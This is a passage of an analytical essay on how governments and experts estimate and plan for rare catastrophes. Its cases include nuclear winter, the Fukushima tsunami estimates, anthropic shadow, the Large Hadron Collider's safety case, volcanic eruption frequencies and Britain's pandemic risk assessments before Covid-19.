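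The committee also criticised the older studies for being too extreme. Many had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than today's arsenals hold. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war* reports that the committee asked for more attention to the "realm of possible outcomes". The criticism was fair, and the list still included a war with 2,000 warheads.

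In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel to carry out a second study, on the effects of nuclear war on the climate, agriculture, health and the world economy. The panel's 21 members will also cover radiological effects, which the American study did not. The panel is due to report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The United Nations last carried out a broad study of this kind in 1988. In April 2026 the panel consulted governments, scientists and campaigners in New York, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026).

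Only France, Russia and Britain voted against creating the UN panel to study the effects of nuclear war. China voted for it, and the United States and most of the other nuclear-armed states abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*. Britain's government had already left nuclear winter out of its published risk register when it opposed this study, which could help to fill the gap, though a vote against one panel doesn't prove that a government wants to avoid the subject.

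### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

The engineers who designed the Fukushima Daiichi power station in the 1960s assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres. Waves from an earthquake in Chile had reached about that height at a nearby port in 1960. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to about 6 metres in 2009. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea.

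By then there were much higher estimates. In July 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research body concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. In 2008 Tokyo Electric's own engineers commissioned a calculation of what this would mean for the site, which gave a wave of up to 15.7 metres. They presented the result in June to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division. In July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further, and the company built no new defences in the meantime.

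Geologists had meanwhile been tracing sand left by a tsunami in the year 869. Tokyo Electric used their work to calculate a wave of around 9 metres and told the nuclear regulator in 2009. The regulator ordered no immediate change. It received the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami of roughly 14 to 15 metres flooded the site and knocked out most of the emergency power, and three reactors melted down.

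Managers at Fukushima had sent the estimate of the worst wave away for more study, much as the Environmental Protection Agency had agreed to wait for the reactor study in the 1970s. Nobody had declared the wave too improbable to discuss. Muto argued in his defence that the estimate relied on a disputed assumption and that the engineers' society was the right body to examine it. Japanese courts acquitted him of criminal negligence, and the verdict became final in 2025. The commission appointed by Japan's parliament had been harsher in 2012, calling the accident man-made. Both views are defensible. A manager can reasonably ask for a second opinion on a startling number, but the company could have protected its generators from flooding while it waited.

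### How the general explanations fit the cases

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember it happening. The 3.1-metre design height at Fukushima is an almost pure example, because the engineers based it on the largest wave recently measured nearby. A few decades of records are little help in estimating a wave that comes once in a thousand years. Class 9 is another example, because the policy changed only after a reactor had melted, even though the 1975 reactor study had already shown that the excluded accidents mattered most.

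Some officials recognise this pattern in their own work. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people involved in policy on artificial intelligence or biotechnology, including civil servants in Britain, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission. The interviewees widely regarded existing policies on catastrophic risk as inadequate, and several thought the policies would improve only after a sizeable disaster. The sample was small and recruited largely through personal contacts, so it is not representative, but the interviews suggest that insiders can recognise a danger and still not expect their institutions to deal with it.

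Another reason is that voters seldom reward politicians for preventing a disaster, and other countries benefit from pandemic prevention without helping to pay for it. Eden describes how American officials rehearsed a pandemic with Donald Trump's incoming team a week before he took office in 2017, and warned of shortages of ventilators and antiviral drugs. The White House later dismantled the unit responsible for such preparations. The lack of political reward probably made that easier, although Eden puts more weight on staff turnover and the president's distrust of his scientific advisers.

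The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener combines several of these ideas in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking a little more. Communities often learn to prevent this because they can see the fish disappearing, but they get no such practice with very rare catastrophes. Wiener adds that people become numb to very large numbers of deaths, and that the law deters the largest disasters least because there may be no courts left afterwards.

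Nuclear war fits this account better than reactor accidents do. Three Mile Island was serious, but it left the regulator, the courts and the public in place to draw lessons from it, while a large nuclear war might leave none of them. The numbing is harder to demonstrate. Psychologists can observe it in individuals, but the planners Eden describes could overlook 100 million deaths without being numb to them, because their formulas never produced that figure.

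The sociologist Lee Clarke argues, more cynically, that some disaster plans serve mainly to persuade the public, and often the organisation itself, that the danger is under control. *Mission Improbable* (1999) examines plans for cleaning up enormous oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a reactor accident, and protecting Americans in a nuclear war. Clarke calls them "fantasy documents". The planners had little or no experience of such operations, so they compared them to familiar ones. Civil defence planners, for instance, likened emptying the cities before a nuclear attack to evacuating people ahead of a hurricane.

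The two-page accident summaries of the 1970s look a lot like fantasy documents. They all concluded that the risks were very low, and they left out the accidents that might have suggested otherwise. The commissioners of 1980 offered reassurance before the analysis was done when they predicted that fuller reviews would reach similar conclusions. But thin summaries don't prove a wish to reassure, because busy staff with a standard form would have produced much the same two pages.

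The limited scope of the war planners' task seems to me the best-supported explanation of their behaviour. They had to damage targets, and somebody else was supposed to think about famine. The documents show this directly, whereas psychological explanations have to be inferred. The limited task also explains, as ignorance can't, why the planning staff kept leaving firestorms out of their plans while Burke, the head of the navy, wrote in 1960 that many were certain.

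### The case for leaving extremes out

Agencies can't plan for everything. A regulator that spent its time on the most extreme accident it could imagine would have less time for leaking valves and tired operators, which cause trouble every year. British officials have defended using a single planning scenario for each risk on similar grounds. Some catastrophes are also too large for any one agency to handle. No reactor regulator can prepare a country for a nuclear winter, and a chapter on it in the regulator's emergency plan would probably be the kind of fantasy document Clarke describes.

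Planners also risk being misled by a good story. People can invent any number of disasters that would kill billions, and if planners had to take every one seriously, the loudest advocate could set their priorities. A long record without a catastrophe can put a rough upper limit on how often one happens, but a new technology may have no record.

These are good arguments, but they don't excuse much in the three cases, because experts in each field had already studied the danger. The reactor regulators had a study of core melts, and describing its results for each site would have taken a modest amount of work. Brode had developed a way to calculate fire damage before the navy's Colley stopped the research. At Fukushima, the estimate came from the company's own engineers.

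The comparison is a little unfair, however, because historians write books about exclusions that turned out badly or look indefensible. Agencies also set aside hundreds of extreme scenarios that never happened, and preparing for those would have wasted a great deal of money, but historians don't write about them. The cases show that knowledgeable organisations sometimes exclude the wrong things, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

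### Can cost-benefit analysis do better?

A fairer method would compare extreme and ordinary scenarios on the same scale. American agencies already use cost-benefit analysis for this, adding up the expected gains and losses from a proposed rule. But *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) found no public regulatory assessment that tried to calculate the value of reducing pandemics or preventing bioterrorism. Some of the climate models behind official estimates of the cost of carbon left out extreme warming, and the Supreme Court has let agencies treat some small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

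Agencies leave out the worst outcomes partly because the probabilities of extreme events are hard to estimate. Suppose scientists are 90% sure that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by between two and five degrees. That leaves about a 5% chance of more than five degrees. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, warming of more than six degrees is very unlikely. If the distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes remain fairly probable, there could be more than a 1% chance of ten degrees. The evidence doesn't show which distribution is right, yet most of the expected damage may depend on which one is used.

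The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, so a government would have to spend almost everything it had on avoiding the catastrophe. Analysts can prevent this by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be, but the answer then depends heavily on where they set the limit. The standard method can therefore give an extreme risk almost no weight or almost all the weight, depending on assumptions that nobody can check.

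A related difficulty, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that a tiny chance of preventing human extinction can outweigh a near-certain chance of saving thousands of lives. Phillips-Robins argues that officials should be more sceptical of an estimate when the claimed benefit is larger. If the probability they assign falls faster than the claimed benefit rises, the more extravagant proposal has the smaller expected benefit. He wants agencies to start with the numbers and then make a plausible case in words, so that no policy depends entirely on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss.

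He rejects the main alternative, the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against extreme threats even when they can't estimate the probability. Research on dangerous viruses might prevent the next pandemic or cause it, so a rule to avoid the worst outcome doesn't settle whether officials should allow the research. He also argues that officials can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them, since if they do nothing they are assuming the risk is small. That seems right, and it applies to the planners who left out fire, but writing down the probability they had assumed wouldn't necessarily have made it accurate.

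In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley try to justify more spending on catastrophes by appealing to the interests of people who are already alive. They point out that many voters don't accept the common argument that extinction would prevent vast numbers of future people from living, and that this argument would justify almost unlimited sacrifices today.

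They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and take most of their probabilities from Toby Ord. Over the next hundred years, they put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% from artificial intelligence, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. If a catastrophe killed 5 billion of 9 billion people, the average American's chance of dying in one in the next decade would be about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

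A rough calculation shows why the argument is powerful. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at around 10 million dollars or more. At that price, a programme costing 10 billion dollars has to save 1,000 lives on average to break even. With 340 million Americans at risk, it would break even if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by about 1 in 190,000. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, that means lowering the risk for the decade from 1.85% to 1.8495%. Even if the true risk is a hundredth of their estimate, the programme would break even by removing about 3% of it.

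Their inputs are easy to dispute. More than half of the total comes from artificial intelligence, which they describe as the most speculative of the three estimates. They also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, a figure that depends on the famine that the National Academies could not quantify. But removing any one of the three risks still leaves at least 8% for the century, and the conclusion holds even with much larger errors than that.

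The weak point is the programme's effect. Nobody could observe a reduction of 1 in 190,000, so a programme that achieved it would look the same as one that achieved nothing, and almost any scheme with a plausible rationale could claim to pass. Shulman and Thornley make a strong case that governments should spend more on catastrophes in total, but an official choosing between two laboratories or two stockpiles would still need the kind of detailed, checkable reasoning that Phillips-Robins asks for.

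His other proposals address agencies that never look for extreme risks. Each agency would keep a register of those in its field, and would not dismiss one merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. An executive order would require agencies to send the White House an annual report on these risks, with expert estimates and suggestions for reducing them. He also wanted to add guidance on catastrophes to Circular A-4, the White House's instructions for cost-benefit analysis. The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023, but in 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version.

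Annual reports could easily become fantasy documents. Phillips-Robins himself notes that an existing order makes agencies submit their plans each year, and that this seems to have become a formality. The reports would also do little about nuclear winter, for which no single agency could offer a remedy. They would be more useful where somebody in the organisation already has an alarming estimate but no obligation to pass it on. An organisation with limited money has reason to hesitate before building a sea wall, but sending an estimate to the regulator costs almost nothing. Tokyo Electric had its 15.7-metre estimate by mid-2008. If it had been required to report such figures annually, the regulator would have seen the estimate at least twice before the tsunami.

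## What can be inferred about a catastrophe that has never happened?

Cost-benefit analysis needs a probability for each disaster, and analysts usually estimate it by counting past cases. A disaster that has never happened leaves no cases to count, but its probability can still be above zero. A long period without the disaster is still evidence that the danger is low, because such a period would be surprising if the danger were high.

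### The rule of three

Suppose a disaster has the same chance, p, of happening each year, and that one year has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through a year without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often reject any value of p that would make the observed record less than 5% likely. The highest value that passes this test satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

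Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so if nothing has happened in n years, the 95% upper bound on the annual chance is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. For the 81 years from 1946 to 2026, the highest annual risk reasonably compatible with that record is about 3.7% (3/81), and many lower risks fit it better.

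| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.3% | 78% | 26% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

For a catastrophe that has never happened, the annual probability that best fits the record is zero, which hardly anyone believes. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites two published estimates of the annual probability of an inadvertent nuclear war, 1% and 0.3% to 3%. The absence of such a war since 1945 doesn't rule out any of these figures, although over a century they imply anything from about a one-in-four chance of war to near certainty.

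The record alone also doesn't establish a 95% chance that the true risk is below 3.7%. That probability depends on what someone believed before seeing the record, and a person with strong reasons to expect war could reasonably remain worried after 81 years of peace. The assumption of a constant risk is doubtful too, since arsenals, alliances and warning systems have all changed. Only the United States had the bomb until 1949, and starting the count in 1950 raises the bound to 3.9%.

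The rule is more informative when the record is long. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 200,000 years, which puts the upper bound on extinction from natural causes at about 0.15% per century. This is somewhat reassuring about asteroids and volcanoes, but it doesn't apply to recently invented weapons. For a technology with a ten-year record, the bound is about 26% a year, so the record provides almost no information.

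### People can only look back on a history they survived

Nobody will ever find the extinction of their own species in the geological record, however often eruptions or asteroid impacts wipe out intelligent life. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this leads people to underestimate the risk from the most destructive natural hazards. The "shadow" is the range of possible events that observers could never find in their own recent past.

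Their simplest example is a huge eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a given period and a 10% chance of leaving survivors if it does. Among 1,000 planets like the Earth, the eruption would happen on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or one in 11, would have traces of an eruption in their rocks. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times the rate found in the survivors' rocks.

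If P is the chance of the eruption and Q is the chance of surviving it, the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records deserve no confidence as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone.

They expect the bias to affect uncertain hazards that could have destroyed humanity or its ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Asteroid impacts, super-eruptions, exploding stars and extreme solar flares all qualify to some degree. For example, geologists could never find a crater left by a 100-kilometre asteroid in the last million years, because the impact would have wiped out humanity or its ancestors.

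The bias depends on extinction, so it has little bearing on smaller catastrophes. If an eruption killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could record it.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that survivors of a dangerous history tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but argues that their long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and that the two effects cancel out. Correcting only for the missing eruptions is a form of base-rate neglect, like interpreting a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

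Suppose people look back over a longer history of 11 periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. If the chance of an eruption was one in two per period, about one planet in 1,900 would have that history. If the chance was one in 11, about one planet in 26 would. Finding one eruption therefore favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption reduces both proportions by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio.

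Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geology. She would exist whatever had happened on Earth, so she has no reason to correct for her own survival and would take the observed frequency of eruptions at face value. An Earthling with the same geological evidence should agree with her. The only knowledge they can't share is which of them is which, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect their estimates.

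People usually compare the shadow to a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish in it learns almost nothing about the small ones, because those slip through. The analogy is imperfect because the fish in the pond don't normally affect the size of the holes, whereas the frequency of catastrophes heavily affects whether life on Earth survives.

The disagreement affects some estimates less than the rhetoric suggests. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to avoid the bias when estimating the risk of cosmic catastrophes that would destroy whole regions of space. They took the existence of observers for granted and used the date of the Earth's formation as evidence. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. By Thomas's account, this method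 gives an average interval of at least 2.5 billion years. Applying the same 5% test to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, without correcting for the bias, gives about 4.5 billion years by the rule of three.

Thomas's reply assumes that people should match their confidence to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers exist, which some philosophers dispute. The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* also rejects the correction, though its author professes extreme uncertainty. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, objects more broadly that anthropic arguments treat an ordinary selection problem as if it were peculiar to observers. On balance Thomas seems to be right, and a government has no good reason to multiply a geologist's estimate by 5.5.

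### When the calculation may be wrong

Scientists can sometimes calculate the probability of an unprecedented disaster from theory, and the answer may be extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument. Then

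P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A). The full answer also needs the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of disaster if it is.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of the disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the reported figure.

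One in 1,000 is not an especially pessimistic guess for the rate of serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of doses wrong, although patients' lives depend on their accuracy. Physicists may well be more careful with arithmetic, but they can also choose the wrong model or rely on a theory that later proves inadequate.

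Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were experts who knew that the stakes were high, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

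### The collider's safety case

Ord and colleagues applied their argument to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth, or "strange matter" that could turn the planet into more strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar and even more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars. They used this long record of natural collisions as evidence because there was no record of collider accidents.

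The comparison with cosmic rays isn't exact, because anything a cosmic ray creates would be moving fast and might pass through the Earth, while a head-on collision in an accelerator could leave something slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this difference for black holes in 2008. Several theories predict that tiny black holes would decay at once. If those theories are wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays should keep an electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If they could somehow lose their charge, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

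Ord and colleagues admired this design because each argument covers the possible failure of the one before, but they still thought the safety case was incomplete. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety case was only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. Nobody had argued that it was that low, so Ord and colleagues wanted people from outside physics to examine the question too.

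*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study, uses the same argument to discuss how courts should handle such risks. The question was a practical one because opponents had sued to stop the collider. The study reports that Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, and replies that the safety assessment itself has something like a one in 10 or one in 100 chance of being wrong. That estimate may be too high for a safety case with several independent parts. But the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure applies only if the argument behind it is correct, and judges also need to know how likely that is.

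The argument's weak point is the chance of disaster if the safety report is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. A mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous, and most flawed safety reports probably concern things that are safe anyway. If this chance in the earlier example were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total risk would be only about two in a billion. Their argument is a good reason to distrust the original estimate of one in a billion, but it can't establish that the true risk is one in a million.

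Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They answer that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to end in disaster. For the collider, physicists had at least described possible mechanisms. A mistake by Ord and colleagues may not matter much, because even with a 90% chance that they are wrong, the weighted average of their one in a million and the original one in a billion is about one in 10 million.

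One of Ord and colleagues' main examples has since become less secure. An earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, ran for five years on a safety case that left out the anthropic shadow before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the omission. Ord and colleagues treat this as a demonstrated flaw. If Thomas is right, the original physicists were correct to ignore the shadow and the supposed correction was the mistake. Some experts were wrong in either case, which supports the general warning about expert error.

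The Large Hadron Collider began colliding particles in late 2009, and no catastrophe has followed. That record adds little evidence of safety, and the cosmic rays are much better evidence. Even if we count every year from 2010 to 2026, despite the long shutdowns, the 5% test rules out only annual risks above about 16%.

### Other substitutes for a record

Ćirković and colleagues recommend estimating natural hazards from their causes. Astronomers can count the asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit instead of relying on old craters, and look for nearby stars that might explode instead of searching rocks for chemical traces of past explosions. This approach avoids the dispute about the anthropic shadow. It doesn't work for nuclear war, because nobody can observe future crises and count them.

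Near misses are more useful there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that historians identified ten serious false alarms in 81 years and judged that each had a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. They would expect half a war over the period, or about a 0.6% chance of war each year. But the 5% would be a judgement, and doubling it would double the estimate. An alarm that officers correctly dismissed could also be evidence that the safeguards work.

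Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps, and it is the hardest evidence to check. Someone who estimates the chance of human extinction doesn't get the quick feedback that weather forecasters get when they are wrong. Cremer and Kemp complain that researchers in this field have not established how to compare risks when the evidence for some is much better than for others. This matters for volcanoes, for example, because the two best-known probabilities come from different kinds of evidence.

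### How often do very large volcanoes erupt?

The estimate of one in six per century for an eruption of magnitude 7 or more comes from polar ice cores. Sulphur from a large eruption falls as sulphate on the polar ice sheets, and later snow buries it. In *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism* (2022), Lin, Svensson and colleagues analysed six long cores, three from Greenland and three from Antarctica, covering 60,000 to 9,000 years ago. They found 85 eruptions that had left sulphate at both poles, a sign that it had spread worldwide.

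They calculated that 69 of these had a stronger effect on the climate than Tambora, the Indonesian volcano that erupted in 1815. After they excluded a stretch in which they could not match the cores, this came to 1.60 eruptions per thousand years, or one every 625 years. Dividing 100 by 625 gives a chance of 16% per century, or about one in six. *The frequency of explosive volcanic eruptions in Southeast Asia* gives the usual formula for random events, 1 − e^(−y/F), where y is the number of years ahead and F is the average interval. This formula allows for two eruptions in the same century and gives 15%, nearer one in seven.

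Other methods give lower figures for magnitude 7 eruptions. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites average intervals of about 780 and 1,200 years. For super-eruptions (magnitude 8), *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier and colleagues, 2018) gives the same 17,000 years as Rhodes and Kemp, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years.

| Evidence | Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
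|---|---|---|---|
| Geological databases, cited by Lin and colleagues | Explosivity index 7 | about 3,300 years | 3% |
| Estimates in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* | Magnitude 7 | 780 or 1,200 years | 12% or 8% |
| Ice cores, Lin and colleagues | Stronger climate effect than Tambora | 625 years | 15% |
| Geological records, Rougier and colleagues | Magnitude 8 | 17,000 years | 0.6% |

Much of the difference comes from missing data. Erosion and later eruptions hide old deposits, so a plain count of known eruptions is too low, and Rougier and colleagues adjusted for this. Ice preserves a more even record but doesn't directly show an eruption's magnitude, which depends on how much material the volcano threw out. Lin and colleagues measured sulphate in the ice and inferred the effect on the climate. The one-in-six figure is therefore the chance of an eruption that affects the climate at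 least as much as Tambora did, which is arguably the better measure for anyone worried about harvests.

### One in six and one in 10,000

The University of Birmingham's *Risk of volcano catastrophe 'a roll of the dice', say experts* reports that Mani and Cassidy used the higher figure to argue that governments are badly underprepared. Ord's one in 10,000 is for an existential catastrophe, which would be far worse than the Tambora eruption. Tambora killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and cooled the world by about a degree, and crops failed in many countries, but it did not destroy humanity's long-term prospects.

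The two estimates are consistent, so the ice cores don't refute Ord's. If an eruption at least as large as Tambora has a one in six chance of happening, and one in 1,700 such eruptions causes an existential catastrophe, the overall chance is about one in 10,000. If only super-eruptions are dangerous enough, about one in 60 of them would have to cause such a catastrophe to give the same overall chance.

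The cores don't confirm Ord's estimate either. Humanity survived all 69 of the large eruptions they record. If the rule of three is applied to eruptions instead of years, the chance that any one of them would cause extinction was probably no more than about 4%. Combined with a 16% chance of an eruption per century, that gives an upper bound of about 0.7% per century, some 70 times Ord's figure of one in 10,000. Lowering the bound to his figure by counting only years without extinction would take a record of about three million years. The survivors were also mostly hunter-gatherers, who didn't depend on imported grain and couldn't send one another food across oceans.

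Neither figure is the chance of an eruption that kills hundreds of millions of people. Size is only a rough guide to whether an eruption would do that. In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (2021), Mani, Tzachor and Cole warn that smaller eruptions could disrupt exposed shipping lanes and cables. Mani called the 2022 eruption in Tonga "the volcanic equivalent of an asteroid just missing the Earth", because a longer eruption, or one near more important infrastructure, might have done worldwide damage.

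### Are smaller disasters the only guide?

Sundaram and Mani called smaller disasters the only guide in a discussion of who is responsible. The claim would be wrong about evidence in general, since ice cores, asteroid surveys and cosmic rays provide information about events larger than any modern institutions have experienced.

Researchers can use smaller disasters to estimate how often large ones happen, if the same process causes both. Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, found that the frequency of eruptions falls with size in the same regular way across at least six orders of magnitude, so volcanologists can learn something about very large eruptions by counting smaller ones. Researchers have also fitted distributions to epidemics and blackouts, though human behaviour affects these much more than it affects eruptions.

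Smaller disasters can also show that a model is wrong. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model used to calculate the risk of a very large disaster also predicts the right number of small ones. Volcanologists do something similar for climate effects. One of the methods Lin and colleagues used relies on measurements from the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines, although they warn that a modern eruption may be a biased guide to what happened in an ice age.

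Sundaram and Mani are closest to being right about how institutions behave. Ice cores can show how much sulphur reached Greenland, but not whether a modern government would ban grain exports or a health ministry would follow its own plan. The nearest evidence for that comes from emergencies that today's institutions have had to manage, which were all much smaller.

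## How well do past pandemics guide planning for worse ones?

Covid-19 was the largest of those emergencies, and Britain has examined its preparations for it in unusual detail. A public inquiry chaired by Heather Hallett, a retired judge, had the power to demand documents and obtained risk assessments that the government had kept secret. The inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), traces how officials had used earlier outbreaks to decide what to prepare for.

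British planners worked from reasonable worst-case scenarios, each meant to be a challenging but plausible version of a risk. They had only two for new human diseases. In the 2019 assessment, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people in Britain, and an outbreak of any other new disease would kill 200. Neither scenario covered a pandemic of a disease other than influenza, such as the Covid-19 pandemic that began soon afterwards.

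### Where the two numbers came from

Officials calculated the influenza figure by assuming that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die. In 2019, half the population was 32.8 million people, which gives 820,000 deaths. The figure was 750,000 in the 2014 and 2016 assessments, which fits a population of 60 million, and it is now 840,000. It has risen only because the population has grown.

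A death rate of 2.5% is about the same as that of the 1918 influenza. The classified 2016 risk assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, estimates that 2–3% of patients died in 1918 and that the disease killed 200,000 to 250,000 people in Britain.

The figure of 200 deaths was based on SARS, a coronavirus that spread from China in 2002 and 2003 and killed fewer than 1,000 people worldwide. In 2013 a committee of scientific advisers told the health department that another outbreak on this scale was likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that scale. The department still used SARS as its only model. Hallett calls this a significant error, because it led planners to assume that a new disease other than influenza wouldn't spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

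The death toll from SARS was low partly because health workers had contained the disease. The 2019 scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would work again, so officials were using the result of one successful response to estimate how bad the hazard could be.

In 2018 Clara Swinson, a senior health official, told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century (1918, 1957 and 1968). Three cases allow only a rough estimate. If the risk was constant, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.8% a year.

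Swinson's note gave the 3% annual chance in the same sentence as the 750,000 deaths, although only one of the three pandemics had been nearly that deadly. The 2016 assessment put the chance of the reasonable worst case at about 1 in 20 over five years, or 1% a year. A minister reading quickly could have concluded that the worst case was three times as likely as his officials believed.

### A pandemic "off the scale"

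The 2016 assessment also includes a short passage on a much worse pandemic. Avian influenza had killed around half of patients in some outbreaks, and officials saw no reason why a strain that had adapted to people could not kill more than 10% of those who fell ill. They described the impact as "off the scale", with millions of deaths. If half the population fell ill, as they assumed, a 10% death rate would mean 3 million deaths.

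The officials gave such a pandemic a likelihood of no more than 1 in 200 over five years because the recent record contained none. A century without one can't support a figure that low. By the rule of three, 100 years without one are consistent with an annual risk of up to 3%, or about 14% over five years. Lowering that five-year limit to 1 in 200 would take about 3,000 years of records. The officials may have been right, but their estimate was a judgement.

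The assessment excluded risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in five years, but the upper limit of the extreme pandemic's estimated likelihood was a hundred times higher. That threshold therefore doesn't explain why the extreme pandemic was mentioned only in a paragraph near the end. The planning system needed one scenario to represent each risk, and officials had chosen the milder pandemic.

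The assessment set a lower figure still for local planners, advising them to aim to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths across the country, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Its reasons were that a disease was unlikely to be both very widespread and very severe, and that 750,000 deaths would require national help. Each step was sensible in itself, but together they reduced the planning figure from millions of deaths to about 300,000.

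Sundaram and Mani suspected that institutions may not recognise how far the hazards in their own fields can reach. British health officials did recognise this in writing four years before Covid-19, and gave a probability, but they didn't plan for it.

### The five flaws

Hallett found five flaws in the way Britain assessed its risks:

- Officials relied on a single pandemic scenario, influenza, and on how likely it was.
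- They planned to cope with illness and death, and gave little thought to stopping the disease from spreading.
- They mostly assessed emergencies one at a time, without allowing for the way one can cause another or for the damage that the government's own response might do.
- They neglected long-term weaknesses, such as poor health and poverty, that would make some people much easier to harm.
- They didn't connect the assessment to what the country could actually do, such as test people and trace their contacts.

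The reliance on influenza and the neglect of prevention made each other worse. Planners left all countermeasures out of the influenza scenario, reasoning that nobody could predict how well they would work. In the SARS scenario, they assumed that contact tracing would succeed while there were still few cases. Neither scenario gave anyone a reason to build a system that could test and trace hundreds of thousands of people, and Britain had to improvise one in 2020.

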